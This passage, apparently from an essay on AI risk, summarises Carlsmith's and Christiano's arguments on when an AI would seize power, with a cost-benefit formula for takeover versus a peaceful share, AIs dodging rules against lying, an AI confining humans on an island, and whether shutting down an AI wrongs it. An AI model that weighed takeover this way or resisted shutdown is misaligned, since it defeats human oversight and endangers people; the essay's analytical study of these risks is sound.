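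Whether an AI would keep to such an arrangement depends partly on its alternatives. In a later essay on how human-like an AI's motives must be for it to be safe, Carlsmith names four things that matter: how satisfied the AI is with its best peaceful option, how much it wants the power it could seize, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how strongly it objects to the methods it would have to use. A rough formula shows how they fit together. Let S be the value the AI puts on its peaceful share, V the value of a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one, p the chance of success, and I the strength of its objection. It keeps the agreement if

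S ≥ pV + (1 − p)F − I.

For example, suppose the AI's share is worth 30 to it, successfully seizing power is worth 100 and failing is worth 0, and it has no other objection to seizing power. It will cooperate if its chance of success is at most 30%. If that chance rises to 95%, it will cooperate only if its share is worth at least 95.

The AI also has to believe that people will keep the bargain. A share that people could cancel at any time would be worth little to it. But if they gave the AI something they couldn't take back, such as its own power stations, they might also improve its chances in a fight. The arrangement is most useful while neither side is sure of winning. An AI that expected to become much stronger could accept its share now and break the agreement later.

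### Does restraint require human-like motives?

When the AI is almost certain to succeed in seizing power and wants a lot more than its share, only a strong objection to seizing power will stop it. The AI can have that objection without wanting the same future as we do. Carlsmith, who wrote the later essay shortly before joining Anthropic, argues that the objection doesn't even have to rest on human concepts.

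He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI might also be safe if schmonesty rules out the lies it would need to tell to take power. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether an odd hypothetical case counts as lying and still both be trustworthy.

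A program with a slightly odd idea of cats can still recognize most of them, but its ideal cat may be bizarre. Carlsmith thinks that refusing to seize power is more like recognizing a cat, because the AI only has to identify certain actions as unacceptable, while choosing the best possible future is more like creating the ideal cat. An AI's motives could therefore be good enough for it to refuse to seize power, even if they are too strange for it to choose the best possible future.

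An AI that wanted something badly might look for a way around its own rules. If it refused to lie, it might find a way to gain power without lying, or decide in an extreme case that its goal justified a lie. Developers could make the rule against lying absolute, but then the AI might become useless, since almost anything it said would carry some small risk of being false.

Developers also can't safely test such a rule by giving an AI a real opportunity to take over. Carlsmith takes some comfort from how well current AIs behave in situations that differ from their training, but he thinks relying on strange motives to restrain AIs smarter than us would be extremely dangerous. He hopes that less powerful AIs will follow instructions well enough to help researchers find a better method.

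### Respect without shared values

Respect for others' choices can protect values one doesn't share. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith describes this respect as giving other agents' preferences some weight of their own. He points out that a good final goal doesn't guarantee it, since a superintelligence that wanted to maximize pleasure might replace us.

Carlsmith separates respect from shared values by imagining a group of kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips. Over time, they become richer and more numerous than everyone else, without cheating anybody or taking their neighbours' land, until they control most of humanity's future. Everyone else has plenty of room to fall in love, write novels and raise children, but the group turns most of the galaxies into paperclips.

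Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, because he wants the galaxies to contain joy, beauty and love. But he thinks it is more like losing a race to settle empty land, which is a very different kind of loss from murder. In the second sense of "preserve", this future keeps nearly everything on Frankena's list, although the people with the most power want only paperclips. Someone who thinks we should fill the universe with happy lives will still see it as a disaster.

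Respect for property and law may not be enough to preserve human values in the long run. Carlsmith imagines a future in which love, joy and even consciousness disappear without anyone breaking a rule. For example, people might lose their property in fair transactions until they had nothing left to live on. People who value these things would therefore also need enough power to keep love and joy in existence.

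Carlsmith thinks we owe AIs similar respect, at least if they matter morally. If such AIs were peaceful, people shouldn't kill or enslave them, and should perhaps give them a say in the future. He doesn't extend this tolerance to AIs that want to torture others. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that it would be extremely hard to avoid both creating AIs that threaten humanity and mistreating AIs that deserve moral consideration. For example, shutting down an AI to study its motives might be a sensible precaution, but it could also seriously wrong the AI.

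### An island without a future of its own

An AI might protect people without respecting them. Suppose it keeps a million people on a large island with good food and excellent medicine. There are no wars, and old friends live near one another. The AI doesn't let anyone leave or build a computer, because either might interfere with its plans. It also decides how many children people may have, and leaves an elected council to decide minor matters such as where to put park benches. The island's scientists can't hope to discover anything the AI hasn't already discovered.

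The islanders have survived with only some of their values intact. In Schwartz's terms, they have kept security but lost much of self-direction, which people usually rank higher. They could still score well on the Global Flourishing Study's measures of happiness, health and relationships. If the island had good schools and the AI let them have enough children, their life there could even satisfy all five of Hou and Green's values. Frankena's list captures more of what they have lost because it includes freedom, achievement and power.

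How bad this is depends on what justifies those values. A hedonist would see little wrong with the island if people were happy there. Moore thought freedom had no value on its own, so he would have to ask what else disappeared with it. A perfectionist would object that people no longer use their reason to direct their own lives. The islanders could keep some kinds of achievement, just as people still enjoy winning at chess even though computers play far better. But changing their attitude wouldn't give them back a real say in their future.

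The islanders are safe from hunger and war, but they have no protection if the AI finds a better use for the island.

### Happiness and friendship without people

If no people survived, human values could be preserved only in the third sense, by other beings. According to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Christiano noted in a 2018 essay that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they choose to do. He doesn't think just any AI would make a good successor, but he thinks it is urgent to ask which ones would, and that the question is neglected.

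Christiano imagines simulating Earth and letting life evolve until a civilization appears that is slightly less mature than ours. We then show its members the real world and hand over control to them. Nobody has aligned them with us, but they might have families, friends and hopes much like ours. Christiano finds the golden rule compelling here, because we would want another civilization to treat us well if we were in the simulation.

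A critic replied that we would hand over control only because we expected these beings to share at least some of our values. If they wanted nothing but suffering, hardly anyone would call them good successors. Christiano suggested testing whether they would be generous to a simulated civilization of their own. Another critic doubted that we could predict this without understanding alien societies very well, which might be as hard as aligning an AI.

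This case is also much more favourable than the one we are likely to face, because the simulated beings have evolved and lived together as we have. AIs made by training might have no experiences at all, in which case their future would contain no happiness and, at most, behaviour that looks like friendship.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people who think aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones may be relying on the stereotype of the paperclip maximizer. Its author adds in the online discussion that consciousness may not be rare and that AIs trained on human writing could share our broad moral ideas. Humans mostly don't try to maximize happiness. So for someone who wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind who has it, a future shaped by unaligned AI might not be clearly worse than one shaped by humans.

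A critic in that discussion expects most value to come from those who deliberately try to create it, because value produced as a side effect will be scarce by comparison. He thinks thoughtful people would end up with more similar aims than he and an AI would. The author answers that an AI could make itself happy for selfish reasons, and its happiness would count just as much. This is right if the AI wants pleasant experiences, but the critic suspects that current training would instead give it preferences about outcomes in the world.

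An AI that was indifferent to experience could also create a great deal of suffering. Another of Christiano's readers pointed out that if the most efficient way to control huge numbers of worker robots was to make them capable of pain, such an AI would have no reason to avoid it. Such a future might be worse than one with no minds at all.

Some human values couldn't pass to other beings even in the best case, because they are about particular people. If a grandmother wants her granddaughter to grow up safely, other beings' happiness wouldn't fulfill that wish.
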